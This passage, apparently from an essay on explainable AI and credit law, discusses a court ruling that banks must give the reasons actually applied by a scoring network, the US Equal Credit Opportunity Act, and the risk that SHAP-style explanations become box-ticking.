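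The court did not rule on methods for explaining neural networks or set a test of faithfulness. But a merely plausible reason is unlikely to satisfy the words "actually applied". Suppose the bank tells Lucie that SmartCredit gave her a score of 550 because of late payments, but the score would have been the same without them. Late payments are a plausible reason to refuse a mortgage, but the bank has not described the procedure that SmartCredit applied to her data. Lucie might then spend months correcting her payment records without challenging the information that affected her score.

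The bank can also comply with the ruling. The court did not ask for the network's full arithmetic, and the bank could follow its suggestion by reporting the score SmartCredit gives without the late payments. That would tell Lucie little about how the network works, but it would be true of the system that scored her. A language model's guess at the new score would not meet that standard, however convincingly worded.

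US law has a related rule. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Chung and colleagues think this bars lenders from using any system whose main factors nobody can isolate. But a method such as SHAP will produce a ranked list of factors for almost any system, and a lender could copy the top few into a letter without testing them. Chung and colleagues fear that explanation rules will become a "box-ticking" exercise of this kind, in which companies invest in explanations that make their systems no more accurate or safe.

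Applicants can't detect this from the letter, and a company may refuse to reveal more by claiming that its method is a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An authority with access to the system could rerun it with changed data.
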